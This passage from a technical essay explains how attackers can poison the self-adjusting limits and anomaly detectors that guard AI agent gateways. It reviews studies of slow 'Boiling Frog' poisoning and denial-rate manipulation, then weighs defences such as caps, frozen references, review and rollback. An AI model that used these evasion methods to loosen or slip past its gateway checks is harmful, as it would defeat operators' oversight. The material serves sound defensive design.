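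The picture changes if the attacker controls only a share *e* of the traffic. Ordinary requests then pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance when *e* = (1 − *e*)*D*, so on average the centre never moves more than

*e*/(1 − *e*)

radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 radii, and with 15% it is 0.18. This bound assumes that the average of the ordinary traffic doesn't change and that the detector continues to accept all of it.

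Kloft and Laskov then drop the second of these assumptions. As the centre moves, some ordinary requests fall outside the accepted region and no longer pull it back. Their safeguard is to monitor the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a set level α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and suspends updates. The bound then becomes

(*e* + α(1 − *e*))/((1 − *e*)(1 − α)).

With 5% of the traffic and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, they suggest holding new data back for a time, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

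Neither protection works for a p99 ceiling with headroom. As long as more than 1% of calls are at the ceiling, ordinary calls don't pull p99 back down, so the ceiling rises with each update. The false-alarm safeguard doesn't help either. Kloft and Laskov's detector accepts a region of fixed size, so moving it towards the attack causes false alarms by excluding ordinary requests on the other side. A payload ceiling has only one side, so raising it reduces false alarms. The operator can still restore an earlier version and suspend updates, but has to do so in response to growth in the ceiling.

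Unlimited memory helps a percentile much as it helps the centroid. If the operator keeps every call since the start, the attacker has to fill 1% of an ever longer log at each new ceiling. In the example, the tenth update would take nearly 1,200 attack calls instead of about 100.

### Slow attacks on network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested poisoning on traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn how traffic on different links normally rises and falls together, and flagged traffic that didn't fit those patterns. The simulated attacker prepared to flood one route through the network by adding extra traffic along it during the week before, while the detector was collecting its training data.

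On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. An attacker who increased the traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. Adding traffic when the links were already busy worked best, which made the normal peaks larger. In a slower version called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the volume by about 5% a week over three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading detection. A rule that blocked any weekly increase above 10% would not have stopped this slower attack.

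*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested three poisoning schemes against the same kind of detector and developed a defence that replaces PCA with a more robust method, for much the same reason that an operator might replace a percentile with the median.

### An industrial detector that was hard to poison

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had much less success poisoning a detector for industrial equipment. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal sensor readings. It raises an alert when the reconstruction differs too much from the actual readings. Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers had built as a testbed.

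The simulated attacker could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the detector, including when the operator would retrain it. For example, the attacker might try to make the detector accept a false report that a full tank was almost empty, so that the plant would keep filling it. The operator retrained the detector only on readings that had raised no alert, so the attacker had to introduce false readings in small steps and let the detector learn from each before trying the next.

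Kravchik and Shabtai took ten attacks from the recordings and used two methods to search for a series of false readings that would keep each attack from triggering an alert. They succeeded with four, but only after reducing the size of the attacks by 30% to 66%. One of the four needed no poisoning, because its smaller size already put it below the alert threshold. The other six failed even after cuts of more than 80%. Adding two related sensors to the model then stopped three of the four successful attacks, and halving the alert threshold stopped the fourth. In separate tests on artificial signals, the number of poisoned samples the attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data.

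These results are encouraging for that detector, but they cover only two search methods, and another might succeed. Kravchik and Shabtai think the detector resisted partly because physical laws connect the readings. For example, a tank can't empty while water flows in and none flows out, so a false level reading must also agree with the flow sensors. A ceiling on a single number, such as email size, lacks this protection. If an attacker causes the agent to send a large email, the logged size is accurate, so there is no false reading to detect.

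An operator could get some of the same benefit by updating related limits together. If emails are getting larger because customers are ordering longer reports, the agent should also be reading more data from the reports database. If emails grow without that increase in reading, the change is worth investigating. This check is weaker than a law of physics, since an attacker who can steer the agent may also be able to make it read more data.

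### Who can influence the denial rate?

Many operators will adjust limits according to how often the gateway refuses a call. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, recommends this for a draft standard that scores the risk of each request an agent makes. The score depends on the type of action, the resource, the context and the agent's recent history. The gateway approves low-scoring requests, escalates those in the middle for review and denies high-scoring ones. After three denials, it refuses everything from that agent for a set time. Fernandez gives starting values for four threat levels and advises operators to adjust them "using observed denial rates and throughput data".

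But outsiders can change those rates. In one of Fernandez's tests, an agent made ten identical requests for a financial transfer, each valid by itself. The gateway approved two, escalated one and refused seven. Anyone who can get an agent to repeat a harmless request can therefore raise its denial rate. If the operator concludes that the limits are too strict and loosens them, the attacker has more room for a later theft.

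Ordinary work can distort the denial rate too. Under an earlier version of the protocol's scoring rules, an agent that performed many harmless operations in one context could be denied a more valuable operation in an unrelated one. The current version counts repeated requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. Denials also add to an agent's risk score for 24 hours, so the denial rate on the day after an attack is a poor measure of whether the limits suit normal traffic.

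An attacker can also push the rate down. Fernandez simulated an attacker who knew the scoring formula and kept every request within policy, so the gateway approved them all. To an operator who watches only denials, this looks like a well-behaved agent with well-chosen limits. Fernandez proposes monitoring how often requests run into the limits at all and raising an alert when this rate falls. In the simulation, the alert came three batches of requests before the rate fell to zero. A separate check confirmed that the gateway would still have acted on risky requests.

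Fernandez also reports no false denials at any of five threshold settings, but that test had only 20 requests, far too few to estimate a rate of 1%.

For a payload ceiling, the operator can break the denial rate down by sender and destination before acting on it. If 80 of the 100 refused messages in a window came from one customer's requests, the operator should investigate that customer instead of raising the limit for everyone. The operator can also borrow Fernandez's idea of checking what the gateway would refuse. After each update, software can test the new limits against a fixed list of calls that should never pass, such as a 5 MB message to an unknown address. An attacker can't change this list by sending traffic, and the test fails if the ceiling rises far enough to let one of those calls through.

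### Caps and frozen references

The simplest safeguard is a cap on how much each update can raise a limit. A cap of 10% a week still lets a limit double in just over seven weeks, since

ln 2/ln 1.1 = 7.3.

Over a year, the cap on weekly increases would still let the ceiling grow 142-fold, from 30.8 KB to 4.4 MB. It gives the operator time to notice an attack but doesn't limit how high the ceiling can eventually rise. It also delays legitimate changes. If a new model doubles the length of the agent's emails, the ceiling needs eight weekly updates to catch up, and the gateway stops more messages than usual in the meantime.

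Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, guidance from an intrusion-detection project, recommends updating the baseline gradually, with alerts when a key feature shifts by more than, for example, 20% or when the baseline drifts faster than it has in the past. If the operator compares each baseline only with the previous one, an attacker can avoid the 20% alert by raising the baseline 19% at each update, which multiplies it by 5.7 after ten updates.

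A frozen reference closes this gap. The operator keeps one baseline that a person has reviewed, and compares every proposed limit with both that baseline and the latest one. For example, the software could raise the ceiling by up to 10% a week, but never to more than twice the reference value without approval. The attacker in the example could then reach 62 KB at most, however long they persisted. Stealing 5 MB would take 82 messages of that size, so the operator still needs a limit on the total data sent.

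The frozen reference also goes out of date, for the same reasons as any other limit. The operator must review each replacement as carefully as the original, or an attacker can wait and poison the replacement instead. If the reference already contained attack calls when it was frozen, freezing it keeps them in.

### Approval, trial runs and rollback

Abstractions Lab also recommends that an analyst approve any significant change in the baseline. Reviewing proposed increases takes less work than reviewing individual calls, because each tool may have only one or two proposals a month. But a reviewer who sees only "raise the ceiling from 31 to 46 KB?" has little reason to refuse. The proposal should include the calls that caused the increase, grouped by sender and destination, and any recent change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions that might explain it.

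The software can also recompute the proposed ceiling several times, leaving out one sender's calls each time. If all the messages just under the ceiling came from one sender's requests, leaving that sender out would lower the proposed ceiling from 46 to 31 KB. A limit that depends so heavily on one outsider shouldn't rise automatically. An attacker with many addresses can avoid this test, but has to divide the traffic among them.

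A trial run helps most when the new limit is lower. For policies that rest on thin evidence, Ben Naim recommends an alert-only mode, in which the gateway only flags violations. The operator should keep enforcing the old limit during the trial, since otherwise the agent has no protection. If a p99 ceiling was computed from 10,000 calls, about 100 of the next 10,000 should exceed it, and anything from 70 to 130 would be normal if calls are independent. If 300 exceed it, ordinary traffic has changed or the operator has made one of the errors described above. A trial can't detect a poisoned increase in the same way, because a ceiling that is too high produces fewer alerts.

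When the baseline drifts suspiciously, Abstractions Lab advises freezing updates. The agent then continues under the old limits, which may be too tight for its current work. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a business could cause suspicious drift on purpose to keep a limit from rising. Holding calls above the frozen limit for review, instead of blocking them, lets necessary work continue but requires more reviews.

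The operator should also be able to reverse an update. Fernandez recommends tying each agent's credentials to a fixed version of the policy, so that nobody can change the limits unnoticed. The gateway's log records which version applied to each decision. Suppose the operator discovers in July that an attacker has controlled a customer account since April. Every limit computed since April may be based partly on that account's calls, so going back one version isn't enough. The operator has to remove those calls and recompute the limits from the last clean baseline onwards, which is possible only if the operator has kept the sizes, senders and dates of the logged calls for that long.
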